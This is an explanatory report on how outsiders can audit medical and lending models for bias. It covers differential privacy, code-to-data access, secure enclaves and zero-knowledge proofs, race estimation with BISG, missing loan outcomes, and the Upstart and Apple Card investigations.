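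Many data holders refuse to release small counts. This protects people, but it also removes the results an auditor needs to check for bias in small groups. Differential privacy instead adds random noise to results so that no one person's record can be inferred from them. A setting called epsilon controls the amount of noise. Including or leaving out any one person can change the probability of a given published result by a factor of at most e to the power of epsilon. That factor is about 2.7 when epsilon is 1 and about 1.1 when epsilon is 0.1, so a lower epsilon means more privacy.

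One person can change a count of missed cases by at most 1. With the usual method, the standard deviation of the noise on such a count is

√2 ÷ epsilon

This is about 1.4 cases when epsilon is 1 and about 14 when it is 0.1. The table shows how that affects the percentage of cases missed, assuming the size of the group is public.

| True cases in the group | Noise at epsilon 1 | Noise at epsilon 0.1 |
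|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3.5 points | 35 points |
| 400 | 0.35 points | 3.5 points |
| 4,000 | 0.035 points | 0.35 points |

Suppose the model misses 40% of cases in the group of 40 and 20% in a much larger group. At an epsilon of 1, an auditor would probably still see the gap, because chance alone gives the small group's rate a standard error of nearly 8 points and the noise added for privacy raises it only to about 8.5. At an epsilon of 0.1, the published rate for the small group could easily be 5% or 75%, which would hide the gap.

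Privacy loss also adds up with each question. If the data holder allows a total epsilon of 1 and the auditor asks ten questions about the same patients, each answer gets an epsilon of only 0.1. Questions about separate groups, such as men and women, do not draw on the same allowance, because each patient is in only one group. The auditor should therefore choose the most important comparisons before asking any questions.

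With several hospitals, the amount of noise also depends on who adds it. If the 40 cases are spread across ten hospitals and each adds its own noise at an epsilon of 1, the noise on the total is about 4.5 cases, or 11 percentage points. Adding noise once, to the combined count, would keep it at 3.5 points, but someone would have to see each hospital's exact count unless the hospitals used cryptography to add them up.

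### When the vendor holds the records

In payments and on online platforms, where one firm may hold everything an audit needs, the auditor has to send code to that firm. OpenMined's free software, PySyft, is designed for this. The firm loads its real data onto a server it controls and gives the auditor fake data with the same structure. The auditor writes and tests the analysis on the fake data, then submits the code. If the firm approves the code, it runs on the real data, and the auditor receives only the result.

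A case study by OpenMined on the UK government's website describes a trial, which ended in November 2023, at the video site Dailymotion and the professional network LinkedIn. The trial grew out of an international effort against online extremism after the 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Four outside researchers queried logs of how users had interacted with the two sites' recommendation systems. The answers were differentially private, but the case study does not give the epsilon.

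The trial supports the claim that two willing firms could answer outsiders' questions without handing over their data. That is narrower than OpenMined's conclusion that privacy, security and intellectual property "are no longer legitimate barriers to external oversight of AI systems". The firm still reads each question in advance and can refuse it. It also sets the privacy budget, and by choosing an epsilon of 0.1 it could hide a bias against a small group while appearing careful with its users' data. A regulator that relied on such a system would need the power to approve questions and help set the epsilon. It would also have to check that the firm had loaded its real logs.

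Sometimes one party holds a model's predictions and another holds the outcomes. For example, a vendor may know which borrowers its model scored as bad risks, while only a bank knows who repaid. For such cases, OpenMined proposes that both parties load their data into a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor.

### What the European Health Data Space will allow

The European Health Data Space, the EU law on access to health data, will let approved users train, test and evaluate algorithms, including those in AI systems and medical devices, using health records. The law came into force in March 2025, but access starts on 26 March 2029 for most kinds of record and in 2031 for some others, including genetic data.

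An auditor will apply to a national "health data access body", which normally has three months to decide and can take three more. If it grants a permit, hospitals and other data holders must supply the records. The auditor will work on them in a secure data environment, may download only results that do not identify anyone, and must publish the results within 18 months of finishing the analysis. An auditor who needs only a statistic can ask the access body to calculate it. That may be enough to test the model if the hospitals have kept its past scores.

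The law could make a London-style test possible across several countries without anyone having to persuade each hospital to take part. But a vendor can still decline to supply its software. Patients can also opt out, and if members of one group do so more often than others, the test will provide less information about that group. The law covers only health data, so it doesn't help with audits of loan or fraud models.

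### Labels, refusals and customers

Moving the model to the data does not make the data consistent. In the invented example above, the model may really be worse at Hospital B, or Hospital B may count milder infections as sepsis. MedPerf relies on each committee's preparation code to handle such differences. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026), which presents a different system for analysing data across hospitals, describes this approach as only partly harmonising the data. Code can convert units and file formats, but it cannot resolve disagreements between doctors over a diagnosis. As a partial remedy, every site could label the same invented or public records so that the auditor can measure how much the sites disagree.

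Vendors can also decline to take part. Only eight of the 25 invited by the London researchers participated, and Google was among those that did not. Rudnicka and colleagues suggest that some vendors may have feared poor results, and that the eight may have had models built for similar populations. If so, the published results are better than a buyer should expect from the market as a whole. Other vendors may have decided that an offline version was not worth months of work.

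An organiser can attract more vendors by promising anonymity, but that makes the results much less useful. *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices* (Cleland, Tufail and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 American comparison of seven eye-screening systems, whose sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9%. The results were worse than those the vendors had reported. At the vendors' request, the researchers did not identify the systems, so a clinic could not tell whether it was using the worst one. Cleland and colleagues, several of whom worked on the London test, recommend admitting only vendors that agree to be named and publishing the list of those invited.

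Buyers have more power than researchers to make vendors submit to such a test. A national screening programme could refuse to buy any system that had not been through one, and few vendors would want to lose that contract, though a small hospital has no such leverage. Researchers can also try again elsewhere. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* describes a comparison of four named systems on images from Tanzania, including SELENA+, which had been on the London list but did not take part in the London test.

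The organisation that holds the records is often the vendor's customer. The London screening programme stores its images in software from NEC, which also entered a grading system in the test. There is no sign that this affected the results, which an independent team calculated. But a hospital that depends on a vendor for its whole records system may hesitate to publish a bad result about one of that vendor's models, and so may the managers who chose the model. MedPerf's rules allow such a hospital to withhold its results. A written commitment to publish, signed before anyone runs the model, would make withholding them harder.

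## Can hardware or cryptography vouch for an audit without revealing the model?

In the London eye-screening test, vendors had to trust a hospital and a research team with their software. The public has to trust the team's results because few outsiders could get the images needed to repeat the test. A less trusting vendor may refuse to let its model leave its computers, and an auditor may refuse to give the vendor secret test records because the vendor could train on them. Even if the two agree on how to run the test, outsiders still have to trust them about the result.

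Hardware and cryptography can replace some of this trust. The main options are secure enclaves, zero-knowledge proofs and secure multi-party computation.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that runs code its operator cannot read and can prove which code ran. The proof depends on a secret signing key inside the chip. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an audit around such a chip. It relies on fingerprints, also called hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file that change if anyone alters the file. If a hospital wanted to test a vendor's sepsis model this way, the steps would be:

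1. The hospital and a regulator agree on a test program and a set of patient records.
2. The enclave starts from a published program and creates a pair of encryption keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a file, but only the enclave can decrypt it.
3. The chip signs a statement containing the public key and a fingerprint of the program it is running. The vendor and the hospital check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the published program.
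4. The vendor sends its model in encrypted form, and the hospital does the same with the test program and records.
5. The enclave runs the test and releases a single result, such as a sensitivity of 61%.
6. The chip signs a second statement, which links the result to the fingerprints of the model, the test program and the records. This statement goes into a public log.

Limiting the output to a single result protects the vendor, because a test program with unlimited output could leak the model's parameters.

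Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and tested Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. They had to compress the model because the enclave had no graphics processor (GPU), the chip that usually runs such models. Costs are per 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

| Setup | Cost | Tokens per second | Accuracy on exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
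| Enclave, compressed model | $5.80 | 1.8 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor, compressed model | $2.61 | 2.0 | 52.6% |
| GPU, full model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost 48 times as much as the GPU, mostly because it ran on an ordinary processor. The enclave itself only about doubled the cost. That doubling is the better guide for the many specialist models that do not need a GPU, such as a sepsis model made of small decision trees. For larger models, some newer GPUs have their own enclave features, which Schnabl and colleagues expect to cut the overhead to as little as fivefold.

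Everyone involved has to trust the chip's manufacturer, since anyone with its signing keys could forge a result. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that they also have to trust the chip's internal software and its resistance to attacks that infer secrets from side effects of a computation. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on enclaves. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* adds that the stated protection of the H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. The enclave would therefore be safer at a site that neither side controls than in the vendor's own building, where the vendor has both a motive and the opportunity to tamper with it.

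Running the audit on chips from several manufacturers would make a forged result less likely, but breaking the security of any one chip would then expose the model and the records. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) recommends combining enclaves with physical security and confidentiality agreements.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else. The statement can be that a secret model achieved a certain accuracy on a certain set of records. The proof needs no special chip, and anyone can check it. An early demonstration came from South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. The process goes roughly like this:

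1. The vendor publishes a commitment to its model, C = Commit(W, r), where W stands for the parameters and r is a secret random number.
2. The auditor chooses N test records, with inputs xᵢ and correct labels yᵢ.
3. The vendor rewrites the model as a long list of equations in whole numbers and runs it on every record.
4. The vendor produces a proof that it knows a W and an r for which both of these lines are true, where f is the model and a is the claimed accuracy:

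   C = Commit(W, r)

   a = (number of records where f(xᵢ, W) = yᵢ) ÷ N

5. Anyone can check the proof without seeing W.

The commitment C is a fingerprint of W that reveals nothing about W, and the vendor cannot find different parameters that fit the same C. The random number r prevents rivals from recovering W by guessing, which an ordinary hash might not do for a very small model. If a vendor published an ordinary hash of a credit score that had ten weights with 20 possible values each, a rival could try all of the about 10 trillion combinations until one matched.

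The vendor can publish every output with its own proof, or prove only the final figure. Publishing the outputs lets others calculate further measures, such as sensitivity for women, but gives rivals examples for training a copy. If the vendor proves only final figures, the auditor should specify in advance all the group results it needs.

The proof keeps the model secret from the auditor, but the vendor has to run the model itself, so it sees the patient records used in the test. This is a serious drawback for hospitals. It matters less if the vendor already processes the same records, as it might when it scores loan applications for a bank.

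### How a proof exposes a false result

The auditor can check a proof without repeating the whole calculation. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe a common method called sumcheck. Most of the work in a neural network consists of adding up long lists of products. Suppose one list has only four numbers, 1, 4, 3 and 7, and the vendor claims that they add up to 15. These numbers are the values of the formula

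f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3y + xy

when x and y are each 0 or 1. The check has three steps:

1. The vendor sends the line g(x) = 5 + 5x, which should equal f(x, 0) + f(x, 1). The auditor confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 15.
2. The auditor picks a random x, say 6, where g is 35. The vendor sends h(y) = 13 + 9y, which should equal f(6, y). The auditor confirms that h(0) + h(1) = 35.
3. The auditor picks a random y, say 4, where h is 49, and confirms that f(6, 4) is also 49.

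A vendor that claimed a total of 16 would have to send a false line in step 1, such as 5 + 6x. Two different lines cross at most once, so if the auditor picks x at random from billions of numbers, the false line will almost certainly give the wrong value. The vendor then has to send another false line to match that value, and the last check fails.

This method takes two rounds for four numbers and 30 for a billion. The commitment lets the vendor prove the value of f(6, 4) without revealing the four numbers. Zero-knowledge systems also add random numbers to hide what the lines would otherwise reveal. In practice, a hash of the vendor's messages usually supplies the "random" choices, so anyone can check the proof later without contacting the vendor.

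Producing the proof is much slower than checking it. Xia and colleagues explain that the vendor must account for every intermediate value in the calculation, using arithmetic that AI chips are not designed for.

### Fairness proofs

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that gives each customer a personal fairness certificate. The certificate states a distance, ε (unrelated to the privacy setting of the same name), and guarantees that the model would make the same decision for anyone of any sex or race whose other details are within ε of the customer's. A rejected loan applicant could use it to verify that she would also have been rejected as a man.

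This is a narrow kind of fairness. A lender could leave race out of the model, use postcodes that correlate closely with race, and still issue valid certificates. The certificates also don't show whether the model makes more mistakes for one group than another.

In OATH, the system in *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024), the vendor adjusts its model to meet a measure of fairness between groups on a set of records and proves that it did so. *FairZK* (2025) calculates a fairness score from the model's parameters and summary information about its inputs, which is much faster than proving the model's output for thousands of people. But because the score doesn't use individual outcomes, it cannot show that a sepsis model catches the same share of cases among men and women.

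### From 30 parameters to 400 billion

Researchers can now produce proofs for very large models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and prove that a response came from it. The company released the software as open source, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). *zkLLMPoT* (2026) is closer to an audit, since it proves how well a committed model does on text that the auditor chooses. The vendor can reuse the same commitment in later audits.

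The table also includes zkLLM, a 2024 system that Xia and colleagues reviewed. The times come from different hardware and tasks, so they show only the general scale.

| System | What one proof covers | Parameters | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | One prediction by a regression | 30 | 0.1 seconds |
| South and colleagues | One prediction by a random forest (a set of decision trees) | 80 | 2.9 seconds |
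| South and colleagues | One token from a small language model | 250,000 | 46 minutes |
| FairProof | One customer's fairness certificate | Small network | 1.2 minutes |
| FairZK | A whole model's fairness score | 47 million | 5.7 minutes |
| zkLLM | One run on 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 13 minutes |
| zkLLMPoT | Performance on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 2.2 minutes |
| FlashProve | The next token after 1,024 others | 400.7 billion | 59 seconds |

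The FlashProve time comes from *Maverick* (2026), which also reports that checking the proof takes about 21 seconds. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that FlashProve is more efficient in batches, at about 111 tokens per second on one H100. At that speed, auditing 10,000 patient records of 1,024 tokens each would take about 26 hours on one chip.

For the simplest specialist models, the computing time is already modest. At the speeds South and colleagues measured, proving one score for each of 10,000 patients would take 17 minutes for the regression and eight hours for the random forest. A commercial model with hundreds of trees would take longer, though the vendor could divide the work among several machines.

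Solberg's own system, Sable, proves a 4,096-token run of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, but it isn't zero-knowledge, and anyone who collected about 19,000 of its proofs could reconstruct the parameters. Solberg recommends it for models that are already public.

The vendor also has to convert the model before using most proof systems, because they need exact whole numbers and language models normally run on rounded decimals. In Solberg's test, the whole-number version of the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. If a vendor audits the converted version but serves the original, the result applies to a slightly different model.

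Song's system, FlashProve-Next, avoids the conversion by checking random parts of the original calculation and allowing for rounding errors. At its default settings, it could accept a response even if nearly half of the computation was wrong. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that also checks only samples. Committing to a full run takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a complete zkLLM proof of a 7-billion-parameter model, but the guarantee is weaker. Such checks may be good enough to catch a vendor that switched to a cheaper model, but they are less suitable for certifying that sensitivity differs by no more than 5 percentage points between two groups.

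### Secure multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. Each party splits its secret numbers into random-looking shares. A vendor might split a parameter of 7 into 3,012 and −3,005, keep one share and send the other to the hospital, which splits its patients' data in the same way. Each side can add its shares alone, but the two must exchange messages to multiply secret numbers, and a large neural network needs billions of multiplications. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) attributes much of the overhead to this communication, though researchers have applied the method even to language models. Unlike an ordinary zero-knowledge proof, the method keeps the test records from the vendor. But on its own it convinces only the participants, because outsiders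 can't tell whether the vendor and the hospital colluded.

### How the methods compare

| | Secure enclave | Zero-knowledge proof | Secure multi-party computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom outsiders have to trust | The chip's manufacturer | No particular firm, but the cryptography and software must be sound | The participants |
| Who can read the test records | Only their holder | Their holder and the vendor | Only their holder |
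| Cost | About double on an ordinary processor | For FlashProve, 71 to 93 times the time needed to process the prompt, according to Song | High, largely because of communication |
| Largest model | 8 billion parameters in Attestable Audits | 400.7 billion parameters in FlashProve | Language models |

For a hospital testing a sepsis model, an enclave currently looks like the best choice, because it keeps patient records from the vendor with reasonable overhead. A zero-knowledge proof may suit a lender better if the vendor already sees the applications and the public has no reason to trust a particular chip. The evidence comes mostly from prototypes. Schnabl, South, Yadav and their colleagues all used public models or datasets, so they avoided the practical problems of working with a hospital's own records.

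### Linking the audit to the model in use

An audit is void if the audited model is not the one in use. Comparing fingerprints can show whether the two match. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the vendor also runs the model in an enclave after the audit. The enclave calculates the model's fingerprint, stops if it differs from the audited model's, and signs each response. With a zero-knowledge system, the vendor can instead prove that a particular score came from the model behind the published commitment.

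Proving every score could be expensive, so South and colleagues suggest that the vendor deliver scores immediately and prove them later, or only when a customer asks. Suppose a vendor secretly uses a cheaper model for 10% of patients, and a hospital demands proofs for 30 scores chosen at random. The chance that all 30 came from the audited model is

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

So the hospital has a 96% chance of catching the vendor, but only if the vendor cannot predict which scores the hospital will choose. OATH similarly checks that the committed model answers the vast majority of customers' queries.

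The fingerprint should cover the alert threshold and the code that prepares laboratory values as well as the parameters, because a change to any of them can change the model's alerts. Retraining changes the parameters, so each locally retrained version of Epic's sepsis model would have its own fingerprint. A new fingerprint shows that something changed, but not whether the change matters.

### What none of these methods proves

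These methods can all show that a particular model produced a particular result on particular records, but not that those records represent the patients the model will be used on. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) warns that a vendor that knows the test records in advance can build a model that passes the audit but performs badly on new people. It concludes that auditors need fresh test data, independent of both the model and its training data. The vendor should therefore commit to its model before the auditor selects the records. With most zero-knowledge systems, the auditor also needs new records for each test, because the vendor sees them during the test. An enclave keeps the records hidden from the vendor, so an auditor could reuse them more safely.

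These methods also don't show that the labels are right. A vendor could produce a valid proof of its sepsis model's AUROC under each of the three definitions from the Mass General Brigham study and advertise only the highest. For the proof to be useful, the vendor or auditor would have to publish it with the outcome definition, the patient selection rules and the test program.

Choosing what to measure also remains a matter of judgement. The vendor of the cost-of-care model could have proved that the model predicted costs well, but this would not have exposed its bias against Black patients.

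## How can outsiders measure bias when group membership or the true outcome is missing?

To test a model for bias, an auditor needs to know which group each person belongs to and what happened to them. Lenders often lack both pieces of information, because US rules mostly bar them from asking applicants their race outside mortgage lending, and they can't see whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. Hospitals usually record both, but the recorded outcome may measure the wrong thing, as when the cost of care was used as a stand-in for illness. Deeper access to the model doesn't fill these gaps, because the vendor lacks the information too.

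### Estimating race from a name and an address

US auditors often estimate race with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines census figures on surnames with census figures on where people live. For a racial group r, a surname s and an area z, the formula is

p(r | s, z) = p(r | s) × p(z | r) ÷ Σ [p(r′ | s) × p(z | r′)]

Here p(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to group r, and p(z | r) is the share of group r who live in that area. The sum runs over all the groups, so the probabilities add up to 1.

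Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are White and 40% are Black. An applicant with that surname lives in a ZIP code that is home to 1 in 10,000 White Americans and 6 in 10,000 Black Americans. The probability that the applicant is Black is

0.4 × 6 ÷ (0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 1) = 80%

The formula for estimating race from surname and address assumes that, within a racial group, surnames are unrelated to where people live. An auditor can then either place each applicant in the most likely group or divide applicants by probability, so that someone with an 80% chance of being Black and a 20% chance of being White counts as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a White one.

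The auditor does not need to see names or addresses, because the vendor can run the calculation and hand over only the probabilities. This protects applicants' privacy, but the auditor must rely on the vendor's work.

### What the errors do to a measured gap

Suppose a lender approves 70% of its 1,000 White applicants and 50% of its 500 Black applicants, a gap of 20 percentage points. The auditor sorts the applicants by estimated race. The estimated White group is 90% White and the estimated Black group is 80% Black, and everyone else in each group belongs in the other. The auditor would measure these approval rates:

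Estimated White group: 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 50% = 68%

Estimated Black group: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 70% = 54%

The measured gap is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7 times the true gap, or 14 points instead of 20. An auditor who knew what share of each assigned group truly belonged to it could divide 14 by 0.7 to recover the true gap. The smaller gap also worsens the sample-size problem, because detecting it takes about twice as many applicants.

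This correction works only if the lender approves the misplaced applicants at the same rate as other people of their race, which may well be false. BISG tends to misplace Black applicants who live in mostly White areas, and those applicants may also be richer. Suppose the lender approves 70 of the 100 misplaced Black applicants and 50 of the 100 misplaced White applicants, while its overall approval rates stay at 50% for Black applicants and 70% for White applicants. The approval rates would be 46% for the group estimated to be Black and 72% for the group estimated to be White. The measured gap would be 26 points, when the true gap is 20, and the correction would increase the error by raising the estimate to 37.

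In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) traced BISG's errors in lending to a link between race, location and loan decisions. Counting people partly in each group does not avoid the problem. It gives the right answer if Black and White applicants with the same surname and address have the same chance of approval, but that assumption rules out some of the racial bias an audit is meant to detect.

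Without such an assumption, the data may fit almost any conclusion. In the first example, the measured rates of 68% and 54% fit a true gap anywhere from 44 points against Black applicants to 16 points in their favour. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that estimated membership alone is generally not enough to determine a disparity. An auditor should therefore publish both the range and the estimate, and state the assumption used to narrow the range to that estimate.

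### How large are the errors in practice?

In *Imputing Race*, Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez (2026) compared seven methods of inferring race, using 267,212 loans to borrowers who had stated their own race. The loans came from a US pandemic programme for small businesses, and the study measured racial gaps in how often borrowers got them from online "fintech" lenders. A version of BISG that adds first names overstated the gap between Hispanic and White borrowers by more than 40%. Both that version and ordinary BISG reversed the gap between Hispanic and Asian borrowers.

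The version that used first names was the best overall at guessing each person's race but the worst of the seven at measuring the gap between Black and Hispanic borrowers. So a vendor that reports "95% accurate" race estimates has not shown that they are fit for a bias audit.

A newer method, BIRDiE, corrects the measured gap instead of sorting individuals into groups. Its estimates came within a few points of the true gaps between White, Black and Hispanic borrowers. They were less accurate for gaps involving Asian borrowers, probably because the method assumes that surnames don't help predict the outcome once race and area are known. But Asian surnames often indicate a family's country of origin, and incomes differ a good deal by origin.

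These results come from one loan programme, and the researchers had only business addresses. They note that in an earlier study of ride-hailing data, estimated race did show the correct direction of gaps. But an auditor usually can't tell in advance whether it will.

*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) reports a more hopeful result, using 2023 mortgage data for Los Angeles. It estimated the impact ratio, here the Black approval rate divided by the White one. The usual weighted estimate had a typical error of 10.6 percentage points, so a lender with a true ratio of 0.85 could appear to have a ratio of 0.96 or 0.74. A method that used surnames without addresses and adjusted for income cut the error to 2.2 points. Leaving out addresses discards information about race, but it also removes much of the link with wealth that distorts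 the estimated gap.

An auditor can sometimes use recorded race instead of estimating it. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez describe how researchers have linked bank records to voter files, which include voters' self-reported race in six southern US states. A secure data environment would suit this linking, because neither the lender nor the auditor would have to keep a file of customers' races. The linked data would still cover only people who had registered to vote in those states.

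Hospitals generally ask patients about race, but not always at the first visit. *Bias Delayed* (Gosciak et al., 2025) studied the records of more than 5 million US patients and found that recording race late distorts measured disparities. If an auditor drops everyone whose race is still unknown, the remaining patients are likely to be those who visit most often, and they may be sicker than those who were dropped.

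### Applicants who never got a loan

A lender can check its default predictions only for people it lent to. If 5% of approved borrowers default, as the model predicted, that is good evidence that the model is accurate for approved borrowers. It is little evidence about the applicants the model refused, because it refused them for looking different from those it approved. If the model wrongly treats a short credit history as a sign of risk, the people whose repayments could reveal the mistake are the ones who were refused loans.

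The numbers in this example are invented. The auditor wants to know the lender's approval rate among creditworthy applicants, meaning those who would have repaid.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 700 | 500 |
| Approved and repaid | 665 | 475 |
| Refused, outcome unknown | 300 | 500 |
| Share of creditworthy applicants approved, with no assumption | 69–100% | 49–100% |
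| The same, if 10–40% of refused applicants would have defaulted | 71–79% | 51–61% |

Approved men and women both default at a rate of 5%, but this does not show that the lender was fair. Without an assumption about how many refused applicants would have defaulted, the auditor cannot tell whether the lender refused more creditworthy women than creditworthy men, because the possible ranges for the two groups overlap. If between 10% and 40% of each refused group would have defaulted, the ranges no longer overlap, and the lender refused more creditworthy women.

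The auditor has to justify the 10–40% range, and can do so by calculating which default rates would overturn the result, so that readers can judge whether those rates are plausible. If 10% of the refused men would have defaulted, the two shares would be equal only if about 61% of the refused women would have defaulted.

Trial approvals let a lender measure the default rate among applicants it would normally refuse, rather than assume it. The lender approves a random sample of these applicants and waits to see who repays. If 30 out of 200 default, the default rate among refused applicants is about 15%, give or take 5 points. The lender bears the losses, so it would probably keep the loans small, and people may repay small loans more reliably than large ones. Borrowers who default are also harmed, because they end up with a worse credit record than if the lender had refused them. Limiting the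 trial to applicants just below the cutoff would reduce both the losses and the harm to borrowers, but would give no information about applicants far below it.

Goldman Sachs ran a similar programme after it launched the Apple Card, a credit card issued with Apple, in 2019. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the bank let some applicants with little or no credit history, whom it would otherwise have refused, share their record of buying Apple devices. It approved some of them, with credit limits of at most $2,500. The bank ended the programme after deciding that the purchase data did not make its predictions more accurate. Because it did not choose whom to approve at random, the repayments could not show how refused applicants in general would have repaid.

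The missing outcomes are concentrated among people with the least access to credit. Relman Colfax cites a 2017 federal estimate that 26 million Americans had no credit history and another 19 million had too little to produce a score. Black and Hispanic Americans were more likely than White or Asian Americans to be in one of these groups. Credit bureaus can show how some refused applicants repaid other lenders, but they have few such records for people with little or no credit history.

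### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

The best-known example of a misleading outcome is the cost-of-care model that Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019. It automatically selected patients scoring in the top 3% for extra care and referred other patients above the 55th percentile to their doctors for consideration. The data covered 2013 to 2015, so the figures describe a past version of the model.

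The model did not use race as an input, and it passed the obvious test for bias, since Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. In the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

The bias appeared when the researchers compared the scores with patients' health. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average, so the model ranked them too low. The researchers estimated that giving equally sick patients an equal chance of selection would have raised the Black share of those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

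They then trained new models on the same hospital's records, changing only the outcome the models predicted. When a model predicted total cost, 14.1% of the patients in its top 3% were Black. When it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions, 26.7% were. The second model was less effective at identifying high-cost patients, with its top 3% accounting for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the first.

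Doctors could override the scores, but that helped only a little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if enrolment had depended on the scores alone.

The researchers could do this because one hospital gave them the scores, the model's inputs, insurance claims, diagnoses, laboratory results and patients' self-reported race. Most importantly, these data included a second measure of need that the vendor had not chosen. A bank's auditor could likewise ask whether a borrower who paid one instalment late should be counted as in default, the same as one who never paid.

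### The monitor at Upstart

Relman Colfax, the law firm that monitored the lending platform Upstart, used BISG race estimates supplied by Upstart. Upstart also supplied each applicant's sex, estimated from first name, and age, calculated from birth date. The monitor ran applicants from the first quarter of 2021 through the model, with the same loan amount and term for everyone. It left out people whom none of Upstart's partner banks would have considered, so that the test covered the model and not the banks' rules. A separate comparison suggested that those rules did not change the mix of applicants much.

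The monitor searched for a fairer model if a group's impact ratio was below 0.90 and the gap was too large to be chance. The ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. Women were approved less often than men, but their ratio was above 0.90. Hispanic applicants, Asian applicants and those aged 62 or over were approved more often than their comparison groups.

Errors in estimated race could put a lender on the wrong side of such a threshold. If the estimated groups were as mixed as in the first example above, a lender with true approval rates of 70% and 61% would have a true ratio of 0.87, but the auditor would measure 0.91 and investigate no further.

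Relman Colfax, the monitor, did not test the original complaint that people from minority-serving colleges paid more. Before the tests began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' admission test scores and adjusted its figures so that minority-serving colleges were, on average, equal to others. Relman Colfax tested only the changed model and did not measure the effect of the changes.

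The main dispute was over how much accuracy a lender should give up for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that serves the lender's purpose with smaller gaps between groups. The monitor looked for such models by varying the inputs and settings of Upstart's model. These alternatives usually score slightly worse on the lender's accuracy measure because the lender built its current model to do well on it.

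Suppose the current model scores 80 for accuracy but might score between 78 and 82 on another sample of borrowers, and a fairer model scores 79. The monitor would accept the fairer model because 79 is within that range. Upstart would compare the two models on the same borrowers and reject the fairer one if it was reliably a point less accurate.

Upstart's method better tests whether one model is more accurate than another. The monitor also correctly replied that a real difference can be too small to matter. But a range like 78 to 82 doesn't measure what matters to a business either, and it usually narrows as the sample grows. A tolerance fixed in advance would be clearer. Relman Colfax gives the example of a lender that would rebuild a model only after its accuracy fell by 5%, and could apply the same margin to fairer alternatives.

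The choice of outcome mattered here too. Upstart's model predicts both default and early repayment, which costs investors interest. The monitor found that an alternative model was almost indistinguishable from the current one at predicting default alone. The alternative's lower overall accuracy therefore seems to have come mostly from being worse at predicting early repayment, and it is harder to justify refusing Black applicants because they might repay early than because they might default.

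The monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement on this point, though Upstart had adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold. Upstart said it had its own new method for reducing gaps, but planned to use it mainly when a ratio fell below 0.80. The monitor did not verify the method's results. Upstart also proposed a programme of cheaper loans for disadvantaged areas, which the monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to help design. Relman Colfax warned that elaborate testing risks becoming "window-dressing" if lenders reject every alternative that is even slightly less accurate.

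According to Relman Colfax, the safeguards protecting Upstart's secrets made testing much slower and more laborious than when a company does it internally or a regulator does it in confidence.

### New York's Apple Card inquiry

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. The New York State Department of Financial Services, which supervises Goldman Sachs's bank, opened an investigation, which required nobody's consent. It obtained several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and analysed the bank's decisions on nearly 400,000 New York applicants.

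The department used regression, a statistical method, to compare men and women with equivalent credit characteristics. It found that they had similar results, and it found no violation of fair lending law. The bank could also explain its decision on each person who had complained to the department. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit records, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage. But the department criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

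The finding is a credible answer to the question the department asked, but outsiders can't check it. The published report doesn't state how the department determined applicants' sex, which characteristics it held equal, or how large any remaining gap was. Protecting applicants' privacy doesn't justify omitting these details.

The department also asked a narrower question than Upstart's monitor, Relman Colfax, did. It compared men and women with the same credit history, which is a good way to catch a lender that treats similar people differently. But if women get lower limits because more of the mortgages are in their husbands' names, that comparison would find no gap, while a comparison of all men with all women would. The broader comparison can also catch a model that relies too heavily on a criterion that disadvantages women, which is why Relman Colfax did not control for credit history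 at Upstart. The New York report describes no search for a less discriminatory alternative.

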